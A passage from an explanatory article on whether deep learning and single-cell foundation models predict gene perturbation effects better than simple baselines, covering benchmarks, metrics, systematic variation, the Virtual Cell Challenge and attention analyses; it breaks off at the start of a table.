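| Measured gene | Control | A activated | B activated | Additive prediction | Both activated, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The additive rule misses by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and "no change" misses by 1.4, 0.5 and 1.2. The main error measure is the square root of the sum of the squared misses, which is 0.81 for the additive rule and 1.91 for "no change".

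On the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, all seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The overall result was the same for other sets of genes and when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured correlation instead of distance.

The additive rule is a demanding baseline in one respect, because it starts from laboratory measurements of each gene's effect. But the models were trained on those measurements too, along with 62 pairs that the rule never used. A model could have matched the rule by reproducing two effects from its training data and adding them.

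### Surprising combinations

The additive rule can't predict genetic interactions, in which two perturbations together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. Interactions are a large part of the reason for wanting a more flexible model, so a model that has a higher average error than the additive rule might still be useful if it found them.

To identify real interactions, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues subtracted the additive expectation from each measured value. Most of the differences formed a narrow peak around zero, and the team counted those too far from zero to belong to that peak as interactions. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible cases (124 pairs times 1,000 measured genes), allowing for about 5 per cent of the 5,035 to be false.

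When both single perturbations push a gene in the same direction, the combined effect can be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the team called buffering, or larger, which they called synergy. Gene 3 in the table is a case of buffering. Buffering accounted for 2.3 per cent of all possible cases and synergy for 0.6 per cent. In the remaining interactions, the two single perturbations pushed the gene in opposite directions.

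The team counted a model as predicting an interaction when its prediction differed from the additive expectation by more than a threshold. They varied the threshold and, at each value, compared the share of real interactions the model found with the share of its predicted interactions that were false. None of the models did better than the "no change" baseline.

It may seem odd that "no change" can find interactions at all. Its distance from the additive expectation is

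y_control − (y_A + y_B − y_control) = −[(y_A − y_control) + (y_B − y_control)]

which is the sum of the two single effects with the sign reversed. The baseline therefore flags the genes on which A and B have the largest summed effect, and in each case bets that the pair will do less than the sum. Since buffering was nearly four times as common as synergy, this is a better bet than the opposite one. It requires no knowledge of how any two genes work together.

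The deep learning models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were usually wrong when they did. Two haemoglobin genes, HBG2 and HBZ, repeatedly appeared among the top predicted interactions across models and pairs of perturbed genes. Both genes respond strongly to single perturbations. Every model except Geneformer and scFoundation predicted almost no change in them after double perturbations, so the apparent interactions came from these models' failure to predict a response.

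Three of the models, scGPT, UCE and scBERT, predicted the same expression for most genes whichever perturbation they were given. GEARS and scFoundation did change their predictions, but by much less than the measured values changed. If a model's predictions are nearly the same whichever gene is perturbed, they can't depend much on what that gene regulates.

### Genes missing from the training screen

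GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation are also supposed to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that no training experiment perturbed. The additive rule is no use here because there are no single effects to add. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore built a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

- Y is the table of average expression, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation.
- G describes each measured gene with a short list of numbers.
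- P describes each perturbation with another short list, and the superscript T means that the table is turned on its side so that the multiplication works.
- W is a small table of weights that sets how each number in G combines with each number in P.
- b holds the average of each measured gene over all the training perturbations.

Suppose each list had only one number. For a measured gene with a value of 2 in G and an average of 3, a perturbation with a value of 0.5 in P, and a weight of 0.8 in W, the model would predict 3 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.8.

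In the real model, each list has ten numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising a large table by its main patterns of variation, produces G from the training data. For P, the model reuses the perturbed gene's row in G. The assumption is that genes which respond alike to other perturbations also have similar effects when perturbed themselves. Only the 100 weights in W still have to be fitted, and a formula gives their values directly.

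The mean baseline is even simpler. It drops the matrix product and predicts b, the average over the training perturbations, regardless of which gene is perturbed.

The team ran this test on three screens that used CRISPR to lower gene expression, two in K562 cells and one in RPE1 retinal cells. They left out CPA, which cannot handle unseen genes, and scFoundation, because the data lacked most of the genes it requires. None of the remaining deep learning models consistently beat either the linear model or the mean.

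### Moving the embeddings into a linear model

A poor prediction could come from a poor representation or from a decoder that makes poor use of a good one. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could separate these two causes because the linear model accepts any G and any P. They used gene embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation as G. For GEARS, they computed P from the Gene Ontology annotations that GEARS relies on.

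With these replacements, the linear model did as well as or better than scGPT and GEARS with their own decoders. It also beat the mean baseline when it used the embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation, so those embeddings contain some information that helps distinguish the effects of different perturbations. But it did not consistently do better with them than with the G and P it gets from the training screen alone. The team concluded that pretraining on atlases of millions of unperturbed cells had given only a small benefit over random embeddings.

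One version consistently beat everything else. It took P, its description of each perturbation, from a screen in the other cell line, using K562 data to predict effects in RPE1 cells and vice versa. The predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. This fits the earlier point that interventions reveal causal direction, which snapshots of cells leave open. However, this version had a large advantage because it used measurements of what each perturbation had already done in other cells. Transferring a known effect to a new cell line is easier than predicting the effect of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed in any cell line.

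### What losing to a baseline shows

The mean baseline contains no relation between any particular regulator and its targets. If it scores as well as a foundation model, the score gives no reason to believe that the foundation model contains a regulatory map. Biologically sensible predictions are not good evidence of one either. In the blog post *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, ekernf01 warns that even the mean baseline's output contains findings that could fool someone who didn't know their source.

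Predicting less accurately than the mean is stronger evidence against the claim that a model has learned gene regulation than predicting less accurately than the additive rule. The additive rule sums the measured causal effects of both genes, so a model could represent a good deal of regulation correctly and still be less accurate than the rule.

The model could have learned some gene regulation despite both results. Its weights might contain regulatory relations that the decoder doesn't use, or fine-tuning on a small screen might have overwritten those relations. The screen might also contain so little perturbation-specific signal that even a perfect model of regulation could barely outperform the simple baselines. Independent benchmarks provide evidence about all three possibilities.

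### Whether the knowledge is there but unused

*Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* (Csendes, Sanz and colleagues at Turbine, 2025) compared scGPT and scFoundation with the mean and with random forests on four datasets. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The main score, Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and measured changes from control. The table includes two of the random forests, one given scGPT's pretrained gene embeddings and the other given the perturbed gene's Gene Ontology categories.

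| Dataset | Mean | scGPT | scFoundation | Random forest, scGPT embeddings | Random forest, Gene Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson (K562) | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.727 | 0.739 |
| Norman (K562, includes pairs) | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.459 | 0.583 | 0.586 |
| Replogle (K562) | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.269 | 0.421 | 0.480 |
| Replogle (RPE1) | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.648 |

The random forest using scGPT's embeddings predicted better than the fine-tuned scGPT on every dataset. This agrees with the swap experiment and supports the view that the fine-tuned model doesn't use some of the useful information in the embeddings. That information is not necessarily about regulation, though, and the random forest did better with Gene Ontology features. Embeddings of plain-text gene descriptions written by a language model worked about as well as the Gene Ontology features.

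Csendes and colleagues also found that text-based embeddings agreed better than scGPT's with databases of biological pathways, but scGPT's agreed better with CollecTRI, a collection of known links between transcription factors and their targets. This hints that scGPT's embeddings contain some regulatory information, even though the model predicted less accurately than the mean baseline. But transcription factors and their targets are often expressed together, so co-expression could explain the agreement with CollecTRI.

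Their results also show that the data limit how far a model can beat the mean. The Adamson screen chose genes that help maintain the compartment where cells fold many of their proteins. Its perturbations had similar effects, with a median correlation of 0.662 between pairs, which leaves little room to improve on the mean. In the Replogle K562 screen, which covers many more cellular processes, the median was 0.117. The best random forest in the table beat the mean by 0.107 on that screen, but by only 0.028 on the Adamson data. Matching the mean on the Adamson screen is therefore weak evidence against a model. The foundation models' shortfall on the Replogle K562 screen is stronger evidence, because a simple method improved on the mean by much more there.

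To check whether fine-tuning had damaged the pretrained knowledge, one can freeze the pretrained model. In *PertEval-scFM*, Wenteler, Occhetta and colleagues (2025) froze five foundation models and trained only a simple predictor on each one's embeddings. According to *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026), which uses the same workflow to test a new model, the predictor's features come from averaging each model's embeddings over a sample of control cells. Most of the five models did no better than simple baselines, and Wenteler and colleagues found them especially weak on strong or atypical perturbations. Knowing what a particular gene regulates should help most in those cases, because the average response is a poor guide to them. So damage from fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a simple predictor may miss relations that the embeddings contain in a complicated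 form.

A more direct way to measure what pretraining contributes is to remove it. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) trained one set of scGPT models from the published pretrained weights and another from random weights, with the same perturbation data and settings. Over three datasets, with ten training runs on each, the two sets differed in average Pearson delta by only 0.004. They then removed the transformer layers, which let information pass between genes, and trained the rest of the model from random weights. This smaller model performed about as well as the full model trained from random weights, and trained roughly 20 times faster.

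These controls are more informative about the source of scGPT's performance than its loss to a simple baseline is. If the pretrained weights contained regulatory relations that helped with this task, starting from random weights should have made the predictions worse. It didn't, so what scGPT learned from its atlas of cells contributed very little to its predictions after fine-tuning. Wong and colleagues also report signs of a slight advantage for transformers and pretraining in some finer-grained comparisons, though these varied between datasets.

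Wong and colleagues also built a modified mean, which predicts the training average for every gene except the one the experimenters targeted. For that gene, it predicts zero if the experiment was meant to silence it and twice its average if the experiment was meant to activate it. Across all genes, this baseline beat GEARS and scGPT on all three datasets. It also beat them by a wide margin on a ranking test, which measures whether the prediction for a perturbation resembles the measured response more than the predictions for other perturbations do. The plain mean scores at chance on this test because all its predictions are identical. Changing one number per prediction was enough to outperform both models on this test, even though the baseline does not model any gene's influence on another.

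The best simple methods are sometimes nonlinear. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six screens with 86 to 2,393 perturbed genes each. A random forest with Gene Ontology features came first overall, and a random forest with scFoundation embeddings came second. They beat GEARS and two linear models, among others. The second-place result is some evidence that scFoundation's pretraining is useful. But the first-place model used Gene Ontology features, which list what biologists already know about each gene, so a model can succeed at this task without having discovered regulation from expression data.

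### Why the first papers reported success

The papers that introduced these models compared them mainly with each other and with weak alternatives. CPA was often used for comparison, even for unseen genes, and it did particularly badly on gene pairs. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, scGPT's original evaluation included a linear model, but apparently one that predicted no change for any gene it had not seen perturbed.

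A model can easily beat a prediction of no change when many perturbations share an effect. Suppose perturbations lower a gene's expression by 1 on average, and their individual effects vary around that average with a variance of 0.25. Predicting no change then gives a mean squared error of 1² + 0.25 = 1.25, while a model that has learned only the average drop has an error of 0.25. That model cuts the error by 80 per cent even though it makes the same prediction for every perturbation. The 30 to 50 per cent reduction reported for GEARS on single genes could, in principle, have come entirely from such a shared response.

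For pairs of genes, Roohani and colleagues discussed the additive rule and plotted its prediction for one pair, PTPN12 with ZBTB25, where GEARS was closer to the measurements. They also reported that GEARS was over 40 per cent more precise than existing methods at identifying four of five kinds of genetic interaction. But the plotted pair was chosen for its strong interaction, so it is a poor guide to average error, and the later benchmark shows how much the result for interactions depends on whether "no change" is one of the methods compared.

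Some scores also overstated the models' success. Csendes and colleagues found that every model scored above 0.95 when they correlated predicted expression with measured expression without first subtracting the control. Genes with high expression in control cells usually still have high expression after a perturbation, so almost any prediction does well. Other scores use only the 20 genes that change most, and scGPT did beat the mean on those. But the 20 often included the target itself, and a model given the identity of the silenced gene can easily predict that its expression will fall. When Csendes and colleagues removed the targets, scGPT's score dropped. Wong and colleagues found that once their baseline included the expected change in the target's expression, it matched or beat scGPT on the top 20 genes in all three datasets.

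### Objections and limits

Outside reviewers of the preprint, whose review was published alongside *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects do not yet outperform simple linear methods*, questioned whether the deep learning models were tested fairly. They found the fine-tuning described in too little detail to reproduce and thought the models might have overfitted. They also objected that the benchmark used one baseline for gene pairs and another for single genes, whereas the deep learning models had to handle both.

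The objection about baselines matters little to whether the models learned regulation, because a baseline only needs to show what score is possible without learning it. Poor fine-tuning would be a more serious problem. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used default settings and the developers' tutorials where they could, but they stopped fine-tuning after three days, which for scFoundation meant five passes through the data. They also asked the models' developers to check their code. CPA's developers thought they had found a problem and sent a correction, but the corrected code did worse, so the team reported the original results. The team reported no other changes from the developers. Csendes and colleagues offer separate reassurance about scGPT, because their fine-tuned versions scored about as well as those in the original scGPT paper and still did worse than predicting the mean.

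Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used only four datasets, although these were the ones on which the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had reported success. They describe all four as coming from cancer cell lines, and Geneformer's pretraining had deliberately excluded cancer cells. However, one of the lines, RPE1, is an immortalised line from normal retina. They also kept perturbations that may have failed to alter their target gene. Such failures would favour the baselines that predict little change, because the correct prediction for a perturbation that did nothing is no change.

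Another fault in the Adamson data is that the version distributed with GEARS, which many benchmarks have used, labels some perturbed cells as controls. Wong and colleagues discovered the error and published a corrected version, on which the models performed much as before.

Other researchers dispute the choice of metrics, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, describes the matter as unsettled. Average expression may also be the wrong thing to predict for many purposes. In a later talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) suggested predicting outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract. Theodoris and colleagues measured contraction in heart tissue, and a large screen with that kind of readout would test Geneformer on the sort of claim its developers actually made.

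## How metrics and training data change the verdict

Predicting the average response to the training perturbations has often worked as well as using a foundation model. Some researchers conclude that the models have learned little beyond a response that most perturbations share. Others think the models have learned more but the usual metrics don't show it. Understanding how a prediction that ignores the perturbed gene can score well helps to judge between these views.

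### How the average scores well

Suppose a screen measures three genes. On average, the training perturbations lower gene 1, leave gene 2 unchanged and raise gene 3. Two test perturbations, P and Q, roughly follow this pattern but have opposite effects on gene 2.

| Measured gene | Average change from control | Change after P | Change after Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
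| 3 | +3 | +3.5 | +2.5 |

Pearson delta, the correlation between predicted and measured changes, is 0.96 for both P and Q when we use the average as the prediction. But this prediction is the same for both, so it contains no information about how P and Q differ.

Suppose we have two models. Model 1 swaps the responses, predicting Q's for P and P's for Q. Model 2 correctly predicts the direction in which each response departs from the average, but makes the departures three times too large.

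| Prediction | Pearson delta | Mean squared error | Correlation after subtracting the average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for both | 0.96 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Model 1 (P and Q confused) | 0.85 | 2 | −1 |
| Model 2 (departures too large) | 0.91 | 2 | 1 |

Model 2 has real information about each perturbation, yet it scores worse than the average response on both standard metrics, and mean squared error does not distinguish it from model 1. The metric in the last column does distinguish the two models, because subtracting the average response from the predictions and the measurements leaves only what is specific to P or Q. After that subtraction, the average response predicts zero for every gene, so its correlation with the measurements is undefined.

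### Systematic variation in ten datasets

Systematic variation is the set of expression differences between perturbed and control cells that most perturbations share. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) measured it in ten datasets covering five cell lines by calculating the cosine similarity between each perturbation's change from control and the average change over all perturbed cells. The mean similarity was 0.76 in the Adamson screen, 0.50 in the Norman screen and 0.32 in the Replogle K562 screen.

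This similarity comes partly from the choice of genes, since the Adamson and Norman screens each targeted genes with related functions, and partly from how cells react to damage. In the Replogle RPE1 screen, 46 per cent of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25 per cent of control cells. Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute this to perturbations that make chromosomes unstable, since RPE1 cells tend to respond to that instability by halting the cell cycle. The difference was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack a working version of p53, a protein involved in that response.

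The shared response can therefore be a real causal effect. Someone who predicts that silencing a gene from this screen will tend to halt RPE1 cells is correctly predicting the effect of an intervention, even though the prediction is the same whichever gene is silenced.

Viñas Torné and colleagues compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with two baselines. The perturbed mean is essentially the mean baseline. For a pair of genes, the matching mean averages the two profiles measured after perturbing each gene alone, and uses the perturbed mean in place of any profile missing from training. When both profiles are available, it predicts half the change that the additive rule predicts. Pearson delta ignores the overall size of a change, so the matching mean and the additive rule then score the same on that metric.

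For unseen single genes, the perturbed mean had the highest Pearson delta in all ten datasets. On the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT clearly beat it only in three datasets from one study, all with relatively little systematic variation. For gene pairs, the matching mean scored 11 per cent higher than GEARS, the best of the three models. Across the ten datasets, the amount of systematic variation correlated with Pearson delta at 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT. Ten datasets is a small sample, but consistent with this correlation, scores fell significantly when the team removed perturbed RPE1 cells until the mix of cell-cycle phases roughly matched that of the controls, which is a more direct test.

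Systema corrects for the shared response by measuring changes from the average of all the perturbations' profiles instead of from control cells. Every method then scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. For pairs with neither gene seen in training, every method except GEARS and scGPT had negative scores. When one or both genes had been seen, the matching mean was again among the best methods.

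Systema also includes centroid accuracy, the share of other perturbations whose measured profiles are further from the prediction than the correct profile is. A constant prediction averages about 0.5 over a whole screen. The models' averages barely exceeded the perturbed mean's. But in the large K562 screen, scGPT was noticeably better for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. Its predictions could also partly distinguish perturbations that make chromosomes unstable from those that don't, with an AUROC of 0.73, while the other methods were close to chance. So scGPT had learned something about groups of genes, but little about individual ones. Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have helped. Wong and colleagues found that scGPT lost almost no accuracy when started from random weights, which gives some reason to doubt this, although they used a different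 metric.

The corrected scores are less reliable when a perturbation's effect differs little from the average effect. Subtracting the average then leaves mostly noise, and a few cells can change the direction of what remains. A low score may therefore mean that the measurement was too noisy for any model to predict well.

### Checking metrics against a repeated experiment

We can estimate how high a score could be by asking how well a repeat of the experiment would do. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) randomly split the cells that received each perturbation into halves and used the average of one half to predict the other. On the Replogle screen, with 32 cells in each half, this positive control, which they call a technical duplicate, had a larger mean squared error than predicting either the mean or no change.

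The mean can have a lower error than the duplicate because the duplicate has more sampling noise. For one measured gene, let s² be the sampling variance of the average over one half of the cells, and let e be the difference between this perturbation's true effect and the average effect. The duplicate's expected squared error is 2s², because both halves are noisy. The mean's is e² + s², because it comes from so many cells that its own noise is negligible. The mean therefore has the lower expected error on every gene where e² is smaller than s².

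Suppose s² is 0.01 for each of 8,192 genes, and the perturbation has a specific effect of 1 on five of them and none on the rest. Summed over all genes, the expected error is about 164 for the duplicate and 87 for the mean, even though the mean misses all five effects. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise finds that the average is right for the vast majority of genes but wrong for the ones that matter.

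Mejia and colleagues responded by giving genes unequal weights:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (measuredᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ increases with how clearly gene i distinguishes this perturbation from all the others, and the weights sum to 1. The mean can never score above zero on the accompanying weighted R². With these weights, the duplicate ranked first, the mean second and the prediction of no change last.

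They then trained GEARS to minimise the weighted error instead of the ordinary one. On gene pairs from the Norman screen, its median weighted R² rose from −0.068 to 0.555, close to that of the duplicate. An unweighted correlation over each perturbation's distinctive genes also improved. The ordinary training objective had apparently led GEARS to predict something close to the mean. But the training data included the effect of perturbing each gene alone, and the baselines did not include the additive rule, which uses the same information. On unseen genes from the Replogle screen, the improvement was smaller, and GEARS overtook the mean when the team looked only at the 5 per cent of perturbations that changed the most genes.

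In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to 14 datasets and 13 metrics. They call a metric well calibrated if it separates positive controls from negative ones. Mean squared error and Pearson delta often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics passed consistently. On the metrics that passed, deep learning models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive rule.

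These results weaken the claim that deep learning models have learned nothing about individual perturbations. But the weighted metrics aren't neutral, because their weights come from the measured response and so they do little to penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that did not respond. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze raise a similar objection to scoring only the most changed genes, since that leaves out all the negative examples. A biologist choosing genes for follow-up doesn't know the weights in advance, and false positives waste laboratory time.

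The same predictions can also score well on one metric and poorly on another. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and three reference baselines. In one test on unseen blood donors, all nine had a correlation above 0.9 between predicted and measured changes, yet their lists of the 50 most affected genes had overlap scores of about 0.35 with the measured lists. For unseen drugs, CPA predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81 per cent of the affected genes, but the overall size of its predicted responses was less than 30 per cent of the measured size. A linear model got the size about right but the direction right only 49 per cent of the time.

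### Embeddings that carry gene-specific information

A model needs information about the perturbed gene to predict the effects specific to an unseen perturbation. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, bioRxiv, February 2026) compared more than 600 models to see which sources of information help. Its main dataset covers about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. Most comparisons used nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the response to an unseen perturbation from the measured responses to perturbing the training genes with the most similar embeddings.

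The choice of embedding made a large difference. The ten best all came from prior knowledge, such as maps of protein interactions, annotations of gene function and written descriptions of genes. In K562 cells, the best embedding closed 77 per cent of the gap between the training mean's error and the estimated limit set by experimental noise. scGPT's embeddings did less well but clearly beat a principal component analysis of control cells. Geneformer's embeddings ranked below the training mean.

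This is strong evidence that gene-specific prediction is possible, and it does not depend on a special metric, since the distance used was ordinary squared error. But like the random forest that used Gene Ontology features, the best predictors relied on existing biological knowledge of the genes. Their success is therefore much weaker evidence that a network can infer regulation from expression profiles.

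Dataset size helps explain why earlier benchmarks were less encouraging. Cole and colleagues also found no clear advantage for foundation models on the Norman data. That screen perturbed only about 100 single genes, so an unseen gene may well have had no close neighbour in the training data.

GEARS and three kinds of generative model, all more elaborate predictors, failed to beat nearest-neighbour regression with the best embedding. Fine-tuning had mixed effects on AIDO.Cell, an expression model from GenBio AI, where the team works. One version improved when they fine-tuned it on simulated knockouts, and it beat a small neural network that used the model's frozen embeddings. This suggests that the full model was more useful for prediction than its embeddings alone. A different way of fine-tuning the same model made it worse.

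### Learning from the same perturbation in other cells

Models can also get gene-specific information from experiments that perturbed the same gene in other cells. Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues (2025) built LPM to do this in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*. LPM labels each experiment by its perturbation, measured quantity and biological context, and learns an embedding for each label. This lets it combine CRISPR and drug experiments that measured different things. LPM beat GEARS, CPA and predictors based on Geneformer and scGPT in every setting the team tested, and improved as they added more perturbation data.

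LPM cannot predict the effect of a perturbation or cell type whose label it has never seen, unless someone supplies an embedding. Its good results are therefore for new combinations of known perturbations and known contexts. The same is true of the linear model that used measurements from another cell line in the 2025 *Nature Methods* benchmark. Miladinovic and colleagues also list no mean baseline. The baseline they used to represent ignoring the perturbation predicts no change, which is easy to beat when there is systematic variation.

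Miladinovic and colleagues used LPM to look for drugs that might raise expression of PKD1, a gene linked to an inherited kidney disease. Simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, was among the top predictions. In health records, patients with the disease who had taken simvastatin for at least a year had a 26 per cent lower risk of severe kidney failure over ten years than matched patients who had not taken such statins. These records are observational, so the groups may differ in ways the matching didn't account for. Even if the drug protects kidneys, the records don't show that it does so through PKD1, and the researchers say the finding needs further validation.

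STATE, a model from the Arc Institute, also learns from perturbations in several cell lines. An encoder turns control cells into embeddings, and a decoder combines them with an embedding of the perturbation to predict expression. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) paired this decoder with three different encoders and compared each version with ridge regression, a linear method, on the same inputs. The table gives average Pearson delta over four cell lines. "Far" perturbations had measured responses unlike any in training.

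| Encoder | Decoder, all | Ridge regression, all | Decoder, far | Ridge regression, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

The training mean scored 0.257 on all perturbations and 0.073 on the far ones. All three versions of the model therefore beat the mean overall, but most of their advantage disappeared on unfamiliar responses, where ridge regression did better. The regression partly depends on the deep learning model, because one of its inputs is the perturbation embedding that the decoder learned. The comparison therefore shows that the decoder's later processing adds little, but it doesn't show that the decoder's training was useless.

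Zhang and colleagues then intervened inside the decoder. For a given perturbation, the decoder's first attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every control cell, and the vector's direction depends on the perturbation. They replaced one perturbation's direction with another's, using pairs that the model predicted well and whose responses differed. In 90 per cent of pairs with the Tahoe-x1 encoder, and in all pairs with SE-600M, the new prediction was closer to the response of the perturbation that supplied the direction. So, unlike the mean, the decoder's output depends on which gene the experimenter specifies.

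The directions occupy a small part of the available space. The model stayed as accurate when Zhang and colleagues kept at most 32 of 328 dimensions, which they estimated from training perturbations. They conclude that the decoder predicts well when a new response resembles one from training and poorly when it doesn't. For example, it did well on RPL6, a gene for part of the ribosome, because training included other ribosomal genes with similar effects. It did badly on SNAPC5 because no gene in training had similar effects.

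Noise may explain part of this pattern, since a noisy measurement tends to differ from every training response and is also hard to predict. But the distance between the model's own prediction and the nearest training response, which anyone can calculate before doing the experiment, tracked accuracy almost as well. Its average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.81 in absolute value, compared with 0.88 for the distance based on the measured response. The prediction-based distance became less reliable when the team removed whole families of genes from training.

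### Better prediction without more specificity

A method can predict accurately without learning anything about the perturbed gene. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (2026), Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a majority vote on questions such as whether a gene's expression goes up or down. For each measured gene, the vote gives the most common answer in the training data, whichever gene is perturbed. It was right 62 to 80 per cent of the time on curated test sets, but its performance fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data, so the curation had made the task look easier than it was. On the unfiltered data, a nearest-neighbour classifier matched methods based on large language models.

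*A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), concerns a different task. Its models have seen how several cell types or species respond to a stimulus such as interferon, and must predict the response of one they have not seen. The formula for average expression is short:

predicted average = control average + s × weighted average change in the other groups

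Groups whose control cells resemble those of the new group get more weight. The scale s depends on how strongly the new group's control cells already express genes that tend to respond. A further step rescales the real control cells so that their averages and variances match the predicted ones.

Across four datasets, this method significantly beat scGen, a well-known deep learning model, on eight of nine metrics and tied on the ninth, and it beat CPA on all nine. Most of scGen's advantage over adding the average change had come from predicting the strength of the response more accurately. Each test involved a single stimulus, so the study cannot show whether any method distinguishes one perturbation from another, and its results do not apply directly to unseen gene knockdowns.

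A good way to separate accuracy from specificity is to give a model the wrong gene and score it again. If the score hardly changes, what the model learned is not specific to the gene. Cole and colleagues ran a related check on a network that predicts the effects of known perturbations in a new cell line. When they replaced its gene embeddings with arbitrary labels, its accuracy hardly changed on most metrics. The network could still learn each perturbation's effect from the other cell lines, so its success did not depend on biological information in the embeddings.

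### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge, first held in 2025, gave teams the same unseen perturbations to predict. According to BiopharmaTrend, teams received data on 150 perturbed genes, checked their progress on 50 others and submitted predictions for another 100. The score combined the accuracy of predicted expression changes, the ability to tell perturbations apart and the mean absolute error. The second component addresses the main weakness of Pearson delta.

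Competitors still found ways to raise their scores without improving their predictions. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics reports that transformations such as increasing the predictions' variance could multiply a score several times. Random data transformed this way sometimes beat the top models. In a comment on the final results, claudiachu99 wrote that the winning methods used some biology, but that the top ones did not try to predict the size of effects, which two of the three score components ignored.

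Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted results, and acknowledges that perturbation models were not yet consistently outperforming simpler ones. Turbine's regression model, of a type first described in 1970, led the leaderboard for a time and finished 15th (*How did we get a regression model to the top*, 2025). Turbine wrote that, with relevant training data, predictions of some effects can approach the reproducibility of laboratory experiments, but that the Challenge was not hard enough to show that models generalise across different kinds of experiment.

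### The dispute at the end of 2026

Some deep learning models now beat the mean, including on ordinary metrics, and some of their predictions depend on the perturbed gene. But it is still hard to show that they beat simple methods that are given the same information. Mao and colleagues found that complex models did not consistently outperform linear baselines on broad expression trends. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, describes existing foundation models as often no better than simpler approaches.

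Researchers still disagree about which metric to use, and the best choice depends partly on the purpose. Someone choosing which genes to test next may care most about ranking perturbations correctly, while someone estimating a drug's side effects also needs the size of the changes and few false alarms. It is also unclear whether predicted responses are good enough to replace experiments for inferring regulatory networks. Miladinovic and colleagues report that LPM's predictions helped them infer these networks, but Alwani and Wang argue in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* that other models' predictions undermine such inference.

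Claims about regulation are best tested on genes that no experiment has perturbed and whose effects resemble nothing in the training data. A model could still make useful predictions for these genes if it had learned which genes regulate which, but not by retrieving similar responses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every method lost most of its accuracy on perturbations with unfamiliar responses, even though the training data often included perturbations of the same genes in other cell lines.

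Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task than the first competition. Models must predict the effects of gene knockdowns in six cell lines without any perturbation data from those lines, using only unperturbed cells and a list of genes. But competitors may be able to learn what many of those knockdowns do from screens in other cells, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can predict the effect of knocking down a gene that nobody has perturbed.

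## Whether single-cell models contain regulatory structure

A model could represent gene regulation internally and still predict knockdowns badly, so several studies from 2026 examine the models' internal workings. Attention is an obvious place to start, since the scGPT and Geneformer papers both present it as a way to infer regulatory networks. When one of these models processes a cell, each attention head assigns weights between pairs of genes. If the model has learned that gene A regulates gene B, the weight between them might be high.

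### Attention compared with simpler scores

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this idea on the Replogle K562 screen. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the attention between them and the silenced gene in unperturbed cells, then checked whether the genes whose expression changed after silencing were near the top. The attention came from layer 13 of an 18-layer Geneformer, chosen before the test because in brain cells it had agreed best with TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets.

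Attention reached an AUROC of 0.704, about the same as correlation between the two genes' expression (0.703). Ranking genes by how much their expression varies from cell to cell reached 0.881. That ranking is the same whichever gene is silenced, so it contains no information about what any particular gene regulates. It does well because highly variable genes are more likely to show a detectable change after almost any perturbation.

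| Score used to predict which genes respond | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
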